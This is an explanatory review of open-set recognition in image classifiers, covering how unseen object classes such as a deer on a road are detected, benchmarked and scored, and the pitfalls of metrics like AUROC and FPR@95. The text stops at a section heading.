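# Detecting unseen object classes from a classifier's internal representations: methods, measured performance and limits in safety-critical vision

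## The problem of objects from classes a model was never taught

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its builders choose the classes, collect labelled examples of each, and train the program to match the labels. Open-set recognition (OSR) requires a system to classify objects from the listed classes correctly and return "unknown" for everything else.

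A road classifier trained to recognize cars, trucks and pedestrians has three known classes. If a deer walks onto the road or a mattress slides off a trailer, the classifier has no output for either. Deer and mattress are unseen classes, meaning they were absent from the training labels, and pictures of them are unknowns. The classifier labels the deer a car, a truck or a pedestrian, and the path-planning software receives that label in the same form as a correct one.

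### From image to label

The image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before it. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns. The activations just before the final layer are called features, and together they form a vector. ResNet-18, a small network common in this research, has 512 features.

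The final layer, or classification layer, computes one raw score for each known class, the logit. For "car" it multiplies each feature by a weight learned for cars, adds up the products and adds a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the rule for class k is:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

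Suppose the deer produces the logits below. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any image.

| | Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Exponential | 7.4 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 30.2 |
| Probability | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% | 100% |

Softmax divides each exponential by the total of all three, so the probabilities sum to one, with no share left for "none of these". Suppose a real pedestrian, half hidden behind a parked van, produces the logits 7, 6 and 8. Each is 5 higher than the deer's, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and that factor cancels in the division. The pedestrian therefore also gets 66.5%. Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level (the top logit is 3 for the deer and 8 for the pedestrian), which is one reason many detectors use the logits or the features instead.

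Real networks make errors of this kind. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) show a network that labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish from a class it was never taught "hammerhead shark". They report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce probabilities spread thinly over all the classes.

Adding a fourth class, "other", can help if it is trained on known unknowns, such as pictures of deer and mattresses. But nobody can collect examples of every possible object. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues borrow a line that two earlier researchers adapted from Tolstoy: "each negative example is negative in its own way." A classifier that has learned to put deer under "other" may still label a fallen ladder a pedestrian.

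### The rule for rejecting an object

OSR therefore adds a second output. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, set the task up with two groups of classes that share no member: the known classes, which supply all the training labels, and the unseen classes, which appear only in testing. For each test image the model returns its usual probabilities over the known classes, plus a number indicating whether the image belongs to any known class at all. That number is the detection score, and higher means more likely to be known. The decision rule compares it with a threshold:

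- if the score reaches the threshold, return the class with the highest probability;
- otherwise, return "unknown".

The simplest detection score is the highest softmax probability. The deer and the half-hidden pedestrian both scored 66.5%, so no threshold on this score can separate them. A threshold of 60% accepts both as pedestrians, and a threshold of 70% rejects both. A better detector needs a score that differs between the two images, and most research in the field looks for such scores.

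### Neighbouring tasks

Several other lines of research also flag unusual inputs, and they use overlapping names. Between training and use, inputs can undergo semantic shift, a change in what the object is, or covariate shift, a change in how a known class looks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates both with a vehicle whose perception system learned to recognise cars by day. For that system, a bicycle is a semantic shift, while a car at night is a covariate shift that will probably reduce accuracy.

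The two shifts can affect a network's layers differently. When Wang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 images from object classes that they had held out of its training, the early layers responded much as they did to familiar classes, and the activations diverged only in later layers. Street-view photographs of house numbers, which differ from the training images in low-level texture, produced activations that differed greatly from those for familiar classes in the early layers but less in the later ones. Many test sets mix the two shifts. For example, Places, a collection of scenes, differs in both ways from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 object classes. When a model trained on ImageNet is tested on Places, researchers cannot tell from a high detection rate alone which shift the detector picked up.

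Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the broader task of flagging inputs that differ from the training distribution in any way. Mud on the camera lens produces OOD images even if every object in view is a car. Vaze and colleagues therefore distinguish OOD detection, which covers every kind of shift, from open-set recognition (OSR), which covers only new classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most OOD work also targets new classes, so the two fields tackle the same problem but test their methods differently. OSR researchers usually split one dataset into known and unseen classes, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and take their unknowns from others. OOD methods may also train on extra outlier images, which is discouraged in OSR.

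The choice of definition matters in driving. A pedestrian in fog is out of distribution for a classifier trained in clear weather, but a useful system should recognise the person rather than reject the image. Yang and colleagues propose that a detector should flag inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. For most classifiers these are inputs from new classes, but for a medical classifier they might also include scans from an unfamiliar machine, because its builders may prefer that it decline to classify them rather than guess.

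Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one class. For example, a production-line inspection system trained on images of intact bottles flags a cracked bottle but doesn't have to tell one kind of intact bottle from another. An OSR system must also distinguish between known classes, such as cars and trucks.

Misclassification detection looks for errors among the known classes, such as a truck that the classifier has labelled a car. It includes older work on classifiers with a "reject option". Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing this work with open set recognition, because such classifiers still assume that every test object comes from a known class. Low confidence is a sensible warning for the truck, which may lie close to the boundary between two classes, but an object from an untaught class, such as a deer, need not lie near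 any boundary. Bendale and Boult make the same distinction when they describe a threshold on softmax probability as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues first formally defined open set recognition (OSR) in 2013. Their example uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The SVM learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds. It labels every point on the dog side of the boundary "dog", however far that point is from any dog in the training set. A raccoon falls on the dog side, so the SVM labels it "dog" too.

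They call the region far from all training examples open space. A classifier that assigns a known class there has no evidence for doing so, and open space risk measures how much of this it does. Take a very large ball that contains the training examples of the class as well as the open space labelled as that class. Then:

open space risk = volume of open space labelled as the class / total volume labelled as the class

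The result lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for a linear classifier such as this SVM, because the half of space that it labels "dog" has no outer edge. Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius r, and count everything between that ball and a larger one of radius R as open space. In d dimensions the risk is then 1 − (r/R)ᵈ. With two dimensions and a large ball ten times as wide as the small one, 99% of the area labelled "dog" is open space. As R grows, the fraction tends to 1 and the volume of open space labelled "dog" increases without bound. The fraction approaches 1 much faster in high dimensions. With 512 dimensions and a large ball only 10% wider than the small one, less than a billionth of the labelled volume is inside the small ball.

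The classification layer of a deep network is linear too, and Bendale and Boult argue that open space risk should be assessed in feature space rather than pixel space. In the deer example, the logits were 2, 1 and 3. If the added constants are zero, doubling every feature changes the logits to 4, 2 and 6 and raises the probability of "pedestrian" from 66.5% to 86.7%. As the features keep growing in proportion, that probability approaches 100%, so the most distant points are the most likely to pass a confidence threshold. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) concludes more generally that open space risk is not managed by rejecting points near an SVM's boundary or by thresholding the output of a convolutional network, the standard type for images.

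Driving the risk to zero is easy, since a system that returns "unknown" for every image achieves it. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define OSR as a balance, in which the best classifier minimises this sum:

open space risk + λ × error on the training data

The constant λ sets the weight given to training errors. Their solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so the region classified as "dog" is the slab between them instead of half of the space. As the ball grows, the slab's share of its volume shrinks to zero. But the slab still extends infinitely in the directions parallel to the boundaries, which *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) describes as a weakness.

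A bound on open space risk is perhaps not very reassuring. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) contains a short proof that deep networks can satisfy one almost trivially. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. If the functions inside the network are also bounded, every image falls inside some finite box in feature space, and a rule that rejects everything outside the box satisfies the requirement. But that rule would never reject an image, so it could not separate an untaught class, such as deer, from a taught one, such as pedestrians.

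The measure is based on volume, which does not show where images of real objects fall in feature space. Wang and colleagues observed that the features of unfamiliar images tend to be smaller in magnitude than those of known classes, so the typical unknown is not in the remote region where the theory places the risk. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as one of several possibilities, and they leave out how often each unseen class occurs because that is unknown. The idea still explains why a classifier can be confidently wrong about something unlike anything in its training data, but whether a given detector catches deer has to be tested experimentally.

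### Two errors and who pays for them

A system that follows the decision rule can fail in two ways: it can accept an unknown, or it can reject a known.

When the road system accepts the deer as a pedestrian, the vehicle's planner may predict that it will wait at the kerb as a person would. If the system accepts a fallen mattress as a car, the planner may predict that it will keep moving. Such errors endanger the deer and the people in and around the vehicle, who did not choose the threshold.

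Rejecting an object from a known class is often the cautious error, but it can still cause harm. Yang and colleagues write that the vehicle is usually meant to warn the driver and hand over control. A false alarm then distracts the driver, and a driver who gets many of them may stop reacting. If the vehicle brakes instead, it delays the passengers and risks a collision with the vehicle behind. The error can be worse when the rejected object is a pedestrian and the rest of the system is not designed to respond well to objects labelled "unknown".

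How much each error matters depends on the application. A food app that labels a selfie "lasagne" does little harm. A face-verification system can harm the account holder by accepting a stranger, or waste their time and irritate them by rejecting them. For such cases, Scheirer and colleagues allow the builder to set a maximum rate for one error and have the training procedure reduce the other as far as it can, instead of minimising a weighted sum of the two. They add that if the builder sets limits on both errors in advance, there may be no classifier that meets them.

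## How detection of unseen classes is tested and scored

Testing a detector requires images of object classes that were not in the classifier's training data, and a reliable record of which images those are. Researchers usually get both by leaving some classes of a labelled dataset out of training.

### Holding classes out

The held-out-class protocol has five steps:

1. Divide the dataset's classes into known classes and unseen classes.
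2. Train the classifier on images of the known classes only.
3. Run it on test images from both groups and record a detection score for each image.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups, and how often the classifier names the known objects correctly.
5. Repeat with other splits, usually five in all, and average the results.

Results from a single split can be misleading because some sets of classes are easier to learn than others. Vaze and colleagues trained a standard softmax classifier on five splits of the TinyImageNet dataset, and its accuracy on the known classes had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across the splits.

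Most papers report results on a set of small splits from 2018. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain low-resolution pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes taken from ImageNet.

| Test | Known classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 from CIFAR-10 | the other 4 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 |

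The small size of these tests is a weakness. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) point out in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* that a method that works on ten classes of tiny images may not work with more classes or more varied unknowns.

Vaze and colleagues also argue that the small splits leave unclear what counts as a class. Suppose a classifier trained on two pets, a Labrador and a British Shorthair, is shown a poodle and a Sphynx cat. Both animals are new if the classes are breeds, but neither is new if the classes are "dog" and "cat". Two training classes are too few to show which is meant, and four are not much better. In a CIFAR+10 test, the known classes might be airplane, automobile, ship and truck, with bees, porcupines and babies among the unknowns. A detector that separates the known from the unknown may be responding to the change of object, or only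 to some low-level difference between the two sets of pictures.

The number of unseen classes is a poor predictor of how hard they are to detect. In an ImageNet test by Vaze and colleagues, going from 1,000 randomly chosen unseen classes to 10,000 lowered detection performance by only about 0.6 points. Choosing unseen classes that resembled the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

### Choosing harder unknowns

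The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built in response, ranks unseen classes by their similarity to the known ones. In its largest part, the known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, which most researchers train on, and the unseen classes come from the rest of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of roughly 21,000 classes. These classes are taken from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree, where "elephant" sits below "placental", which sits below "mammal". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. Vaze and colleagues added up each candidate class's distances to all 1,000 known classes, then picked 1,000 "hard" classes with small totals and 1,000 "easy" ones with large totals. Each set has 50,000 test images.

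A class very close to one known class but far from the other 999 has a large total distance, so it can end up in the easy set even though the classifier is likely to confuse it with that nearby class.

The benchmark's three smaller parts, which cover birds, cars and aircraft, avoid this through a search for the closest known class. It is clearer in these subjects what makes a class new.

- **Birds:** The dataset records 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, so each species has a list of how often each attribute appears. The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Vaze and colleagues ranked each unseen species by its similarity to the most similar known one. They tried a million ways of choosing the 100 known species and kept the one that gave the hardest test.
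- **Cars:** An easy unseen class shares only its make with a known class. A hard one shares make and model and differs in body type or just in year. This gives 98 known, 76 easy and 22 hard classes. Vaze and colleagues call these levels the most troublesome to define, since two model years may look alike or quite different.
- **Aircraft:** An easy unseen class comes from a manufacturer with no known aircraft. A medium one shares a manufacturer with a known class, and a hard one shares a family, as the Airbus A330-200 and A330-300 do. There are 50 known classes.

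Palechor and colleagues also use the WordNet tree, but they take every class from ImageNet-1K and add a third group that a detector may train on. These are the known unknowns, which they call negative classes. Their three protocols differ in how closely the groups resemble each other.

| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
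| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same kinds | 164 of the same kinds |

P1 makes ordinary classification hard, because the classifier must tell 116 kinds of dog apart, and rejection easy, because a vehicle looks nothing like a dog. P3 makes classification easier and rejection harder. P2 lies between, since its unknowns have fur like the known classes. The test includes new images of the known unknowns as well as the unseen classes, so researchers can check whether a detector that learned to reject the known unknowns also rejects unseen classes. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) uses the same protocols and explains that the known unknowns resemble the known classes because earlier work had found that unrelated ones don't help.

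Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", by inspecting every image themselves, as described in *In or Out?*. They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from a collection of wildlife photographs, and removed any picture in which an ImageNet-1K object was even partly visible. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, they viewed each image beside a classifier's five best guesses. They also removed doubtful cases. For example, a Sumatran orangutan is excluded because ImageNet-1K has an "orangutan" class, although the Latin name attached to that class refers only to the Bornean species. A northern elephant seal counts as an unknown because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion. This left 5,879 images. They did not choose the classes at random, and they note that nobody can draw a random sample of the things that might appear in use.

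Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, wanted unknowns that differ from the known classes in what they show but not in how the pictures look. They drew on ImageNet-21K, whose images came from the same collection procedure as ImageNet-1K, and removed:

- every known class, along with everything above or below it in the tree ("frozen dessert" contains pictures of ice cream, which is a known class);
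- everything under "organism", because the tree is unreliable there ("herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree does not link the two);
- classes that a broader reading of the known classes would cover, as "animal" covers "cat" for a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles.

They then spent 20 hours removing classes that people cannot tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin, and another 6 hours checking for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes. The second rule keeps the test clean but also excludes wildlife, so a good result on it is not evidence of how a method handles deer.

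The most recent of these benchmarks gets its unknowns from inside ImageNet-1K. Researchers test classifiers on the 50,000 images of its validation set, and some of those images have the wrong label. One fish labelled "electric ray" is a Denison barb, which belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. A relabelling project called ReImageNet left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without a class. Its annotators had marked 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, put all 2,597 through three stages:

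1. Two annotators judged each image independently. They had a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. Each annotator decided that the image showed a nameable object from outside the 1,000 classes and nothing from inside them, that it did contain a known object, or that it was ambiguous.
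2. Where the two agreed, their verdict stood.
3. Where they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and all three reviewed the image together. Unless all three agreed, they marked it ambiguous.

The annotators returned 962 images to the known classes and dropped 980 as ambiguous, which left 655 unknowns from 522 classes. More than half of these (358) are close relatives of the class on the original label, such as another breed of dog. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside ImageNet-1K, the annotators confirmed only 205.

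These unknowns come from the same collection process as the known images, so a detector cannot pick them out by their source. They are also hard to detect, because each one fooled the people who checked the original labels. The training images came from the same process and probably contain similar mistakes. If some training images labelled "electric ray" show barbs, a classifier may accept a barb as an electric ray because it was trained to. Fi-ImageNet-1k is therefore better used to test detectors on the most confusable unknowns than to predict whether they would detect a mattress on a motorway. It also averages fewer than 1.3 images per class, too few to show which classes a detector misses. The sample is large enough for an overall result, since Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that an error rate measured on 655 images has a 95% margin of less than 3.9 percentage points either way.

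### Measuring the separation

Every benchmark produces two sets of detection scores, one for known images and one for unknowns. To see how the standard measures summarise them, suppose 20 known images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five unknowns score 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 10.5.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold varies. The 20 known and 5 unknown images here form 100 pairs. All 20 known images outscore the unknown image at 0.5, and 19 outscore the one at 1.5. The counts for the other three unknown images are 18, 15 and 10. The total is 82, so the AUROC is 82%, compared with 50% for a detector that guesses at random.

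**FPR@95** is the share of unknowns that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Here, accepting 19 of the 20 known images puts the threshold at 2. Three of the five unknowns score above 2, so the FPR@95 is 60%.

The detector in the example has an AUROC of 82% but lets most unknowns through at a realistic threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including very strict ones that would be unusable in practice. A threshold of 11 would reject every unknown in the example, but it would also reject half of the known images, and a system that failed to recognise half of all cars would be unusable for driving.

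FPR@95 measures detection at one realistic threshold, but it depends heavily on a few low-scoring known images. If the known image that scored 2 had scored 5.6 instead, the threshold would rise to 3 and FPR@95 would fall from 60% to 40%, while AUROC would rise by only two points. FPR@95 also doesn't measure how detection changes when the threshold accepts 90% or 99% of known images.

Neither measure depends on how common unknowns are. If 10 of 10,000 objects are unknown, a threshold with the error rates above rejects about 500 known objects and 4 of the 10 unknowns, so fewer than 1 in 100 rejected objects is actually unknown. Vaze and colleagues also report average precision, which does depend on how common unknowns are. It was much lower than AUROC on the hard bird and aircraft classes.

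AUROC and FPR@95 share another gap. Both count a known image as a success if the system accepts it, even if the classifier then calls the truck a pedestrian. The **open-set classification rate (OSCR)** curve closes this gap by tracking two quantities at each threshold:

- correct classification rate (CCR) = known images that the system accepts and labels correctly / all known images
- false positive rate (FPR) = unknowns that the system accepts / all unknowns

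Suppose the classifier mislabels the known images that scored 2, 3, 9 and 14. Its accuracy without rejection is then 16 out of 20, or 80%. The last column of the table is the share of all 25 images that the system handles correctly, either by naming a known object or by rejecting an unknown.

| Threshold | CCR | FPR | All images handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 64% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 68% |
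| 3 | 75% | 40% | 72% |
| 6 | 65% | 20% | 68% |
| 11 | 45% | 0% | 56% |

Plotting CCR against FPR gives the OSCR curve, and many papers report the area under it. As *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) notes, this area cannot exceed the ordinary accuracy, here 80%. A low area may therefore mean poor rejection or just a poor classifier, so readers also need the accuracy to tell which.

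Averages also hide differences between classes. Palechor and colleagues warn that a classifier might always identify one known class correctly and never another, without the curve showing it. They also note that softmax gives some unknown images a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. No threshold can reject those images without also rejecting every known image, so the curve stops before it reaches the low error rates that a cautious developer cares about.

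The tables and curves so far leave out one step that every real system needs, which is choosing the threshold in advance. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, describe an engineer who must pick a detector and a threshold before deployment and finds that AUROC helps with neither. Someone could read a threshold off the OSCR curve, but the curve uses the test unknowns, which the engineer doesn't have. Their answer is **operational open-set accuracy (OOSA)**:

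OOSA = α × CCR + (1 − α) × (1 − FPR)

The weight α sets how much the known images count. If α equals their share of the test images, OOSA is the value in the last column of the table. The way the threshold is chosen distinguishes OOSA. The engineer combines known images from a validation set with surrogate unknowns (stand-ins for the real ones) and finds the threshold that maximises the formula on this mixture before applying it to the test images.

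In the example, the best threshold for the test scores is 3, which gives an OOSA of 72%. If choosing the threshold with the surrogate unknowns had given 6 instead, the OOSA would be 68%. AUROC and FPR@95 don't measure this four-point loss, which comes from not knowing the unknowns in advance.

Choosing surrogate classes that differ from the test classes can change which detector scores better. Cruz and colleagues compared their own detector, PostMax, with the highest softmax probability, using a large ImageNet network. When the Semantic Shift Benchmark's easy classes were the surrogates and its hard classes were the test, PostMax had the better AUROC (77% against 73%) but the worse OOSA (63% against 67%). They conclude that performance was consistent when they changed the validation data, and PostMax did stay ahead on the other six test sets. The reversal still matters because an engineer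 may prepare for easy unknowns and then meet hard ones.

One weakness of OOSA is that it depends on a guess about how common unknowns will be. In the example, giving equal weight to known and unknown images moves the best threshold from 3 up to 6 or 11. When unknowns make up only 1% of the images, a system that never rejects anything loses at most one point, which would be far too small a penalty for a road classifier that calls every deer a pedestrian. OOSA also adds the two errors together, although they may harm different people. Even so, *COSTARR* (2025) uses OOSA as its main measure and reports the older ones beside it.

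Older papers often use macro-F1, which treats "unknown" as one more class and averages the F1 scores of all classes. Palechor and colleagues advise against it because it uses a separate threshold for each class, so the same image can count as a car, a truck and an unknown at once.

### What distorts the results

All of these measures assume that the images used as unknowns contain no objects from the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for 12 test sets used with ImageNet-1K. They examined 400 random images from each set and counted how many contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes, leaving out unclear cases.

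| Test set | What it contains | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | other ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | other ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | other ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | other ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | classes from an older ImageNet edition | 26.9% |
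| Textures | patterned surfaces and objects | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | images that fooled one network | 20.2% |
| Textures, four classes removed | as above | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole test class overlaps with a known class. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has "hay". In other cases, an image happens to include a known object. A picture labelled "table knife" also shows a plate, and some of the "striped" pictures in Textures show zebras.

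A perfect detector tested on Species would reject every true unknown and correctly accept 95% of the pictures that contain known objects. Its FPR@95 would still be about 54%, because the test counts those accepted pictures as mistakes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures with known objects, FPR@95 on Species fell by 26 points for the highest softmax probability and by 33 points for Mahalanobis distance, a detector that uses the classifier's features. The contaminated test had understated the difference between the two detectors.

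The test also penalised better networks. One picture shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. A strong network recognised the oranges, a known class, and this was counted as an error. A weaker network labelled the bat a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the system rejected the image, which was counted as a success.

Cleaning the test corrects the scores, but the flying fox image shows another problem for safety systems. The strong network reported the fruit but not the only animal in the picture. On a road, a classifier would fail in the same way if it reported a parked car but not the deer in front of it. Tests that score whole images can only exclude such scenes, as NINCO does.

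Covariate shift can instead make a detector look better than it is, if the detector reacts to the source of the unknown images, as it might with Places, rather than to the new objects in them. To measure this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. An ideal detector of new classes would flag the images in the first set and accept those in the second.

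Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky divided each image collection into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They then ran each detector on every group. At the same distance, recent detectors separated renditions of known classes in other styles from ordinary ImageNet images better than they separated new classes, which means they responded more strongly to a change of style than to a change of object. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the image's rank by nearly 40% under two recent detectors, ViM and ReAct. Detectors responded strongly to covariate shift even on networks with random weights, which had learned no classes.

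Researchers disagree somewhat about how much covariate shift affects the newer benchmarks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky suspect hidden shifts in NINCO, which draws on several outside collections, and consider ImageNet-21K a matching source. Rozumnyi and colleagues suspect ImageNet-OOD as well as NINCO, because ImageNet-OOD's images did not go through the process used to make ImageNet-1K. Of the three benchmarks, Fi-ImageNet-1k is the best protected against covariate shift.

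Many networks are pretrained on a very large image collection before they learn the known classes, and that collection may include the classes the test treats as unseen. Vaze and colleagues noticed that a vision transformer rejected unknowns better than its accuracy would predict. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, from which they had drawn their unseen classes. For birds, cars and aircraft, researchers normally start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes. Vaze and colleagues instead started from one trained without labels on Places. In P1 to P3, every unseen class belongs to ImageNet-1K, so any ordinary ImageNet network has already learned them all.

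The same problem complicates comparisons between benchmarks. Rozumnyi and colleagues compare 15 test sets using EVA02-L, a network trained on ImageNet-21K labels before ImageNet-1K. That network has already trained on the classes of many unknowns in the Semantic Shift Benchmark and ImageNet-OOD, which may explain part of why these sets look so much easier than Fi-ImageNet-1k. Cruz and colleagues avoid the problem by using only networks trained solely on ImageNet-1K. Broad pretraining may be sensible for someone building a system, but the test then measures how well the system rejects classes it has trained on, and doesn't show how it would handle a class that appears in no dataset.

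Researchers can also leak information by choosing a detector or its settings after looking at the test unknowns. Vaze and colleagues left OpenGAN, a 2021 method, out of their comparison because its designers had used real unknowns to select the model. Researchers who report macro-F1 often choose the thresholds on the test set as well. ImageNet-O has a related bias because it contains images that one particular network got wrong with high confidence, which makes it harder for that network than for others.

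Rozumnyi and colleagues' results show how much such a choice can matter. They ran 21 detectors on each of the 15 test sets and reported the best result for each set. This is a fair way to show that a benchmark is hard, since even the best detector does badly on Fi-ImageNet-1k. But seven different detectors came first on at least one test set, and an engineer has to settle on one without knowing which unknowns will appear.

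Seemingly minor training settings can matter as much as the choice of detector. Palechor and colleagues trained a plain softmax classifier on the dog classes of P1. After 120 passes through the training data, it correctly classified 33% of known images at a false positive rate of 1%. Stopping after 20 passes raised this to 54%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. They chose the stopping point using the known unknowns, without using the unseen classes. If they had used the unseen classes, the measured gain would have looked much the same, but readers could not have known whether it would carry over to new classes.

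## Rejecting unknowns by the classifier's output scores

The simplest post-hoc detectors use only the logits, which the classifier has already computed by the time it names a class. They add almost no computing time, and a builder can attach one to a trained network without changing it. With K known classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the three most common scores are:

- **Maximum softmax probability** = the largest value of exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))
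- **Maximum logit** = the largest of z₁ to z_K
- **Energy score** = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Strictly speaking, the energy is minus this last quantity. Flipping the sign makes it run in the same direction as the other two.

The deer and the half-hidden pedestrian from the road example had the same softmax score, but the other two scores separate them.

| | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score |
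|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 2, 1, 3 | 66.5% | 3 | 3.41 |
| Pedestrian | 7, 6, 8 | 66.5% | 8 | 8.41 |

A threshold of 5 on either the maximum logit or the energy score accepts the pedestrian and rejects the deer. One equation links all three scores:

log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score

Both images give −0.41, because the subtraction cancels the 5-point difference between their logits. The energy score always exceeds the maximum logit, by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000. When one class's logit is far above the rest, the two scores are almost equal.

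Because the maximum logit depends on the overall level of the logits, it can also accept unknowns that the softmax score would reject. Suppose a fallen mattress produces the logits 6, 6 and 6. Its softmax score is 33.3%, the lowest possible with three classes, so almost any threshold rejects it. Its maximum logit is 6, so a threshold of 5 accepts it. The maximum logit is the better score only if real unknowns tend to have low logits for all classes.

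### Why unknowns tend to have smaller features

Objects from unseen classes often produce smaller logits than objects from known classes because their feature vectors tend to be shorter. If the bias terms are zero, the logit for a class is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of that class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. A short feature vector therefore can't produce a large logit unless the weights are very large.

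Vaze and colleagues investigated where the difference in length comes from by training a small convolutional network on six CIFAR-10 classes. During training, they tracked the average feature length for test images from those six classes and from the other four. The two averages began at about the same value, but the average for the known classes grew much more.

Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, which standard training reduces. For one image, this loss equals the energy score minus the logit of the correct class. The table shows how the loss changes when the features behind the logits 2, 1 and 3 shrink to zero or double in length.

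| Features multiplied by | Logits | Loss if "pedestrian" is correct | Loss if "car" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 6 | 0.14 | 2.14 |

The classifier's answer is "pedestrian" in the last two rows. Longer feature vectors reduce the loss when that answer is right, and shorter ones reduce it when the answer is wrong. Training therefore pushes the features of easy images away from the origin and keeps those of hard images close to it. Vaze and colleagues expect a network to treat an image from a new class much like a hard one. They found that the length of the feature vector alone worked remarkably well as a detection score.

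Whether new classes produce short feature vectors, as hard images do, is an empirical question. If the training set contains no deer, for example, the loss never shortens a deer's feature vector. If a deer's legs and upright neck activate the features the network uses for pedestrians, its vector may be as long as a pedestrian's.

The magnitude signal adds more on some tests than on others. Wang and colleagues compared the three scores on networks with standard training. The middle column below shows each score's AUROC, averaged over the easy and hard classes in all four parts of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The last column shows how well each score separates ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and sculptures of known classes.

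| Score | Small open-set tests | Semantic Shift Benchmark | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.9% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Maximum logit | 90.3% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Energy | 90.3% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and the energy score as the most reliable choices overall. But these two scores show their clear advantage on ImageNet-R, whose images contain no new classes, and the three scores tie on the benchmark built to isolate new classes. The advantage is of little use to a road system because it helps flag known objects that look unusual, such as an unusual-looking pedestrian.

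### The baseline that caught up

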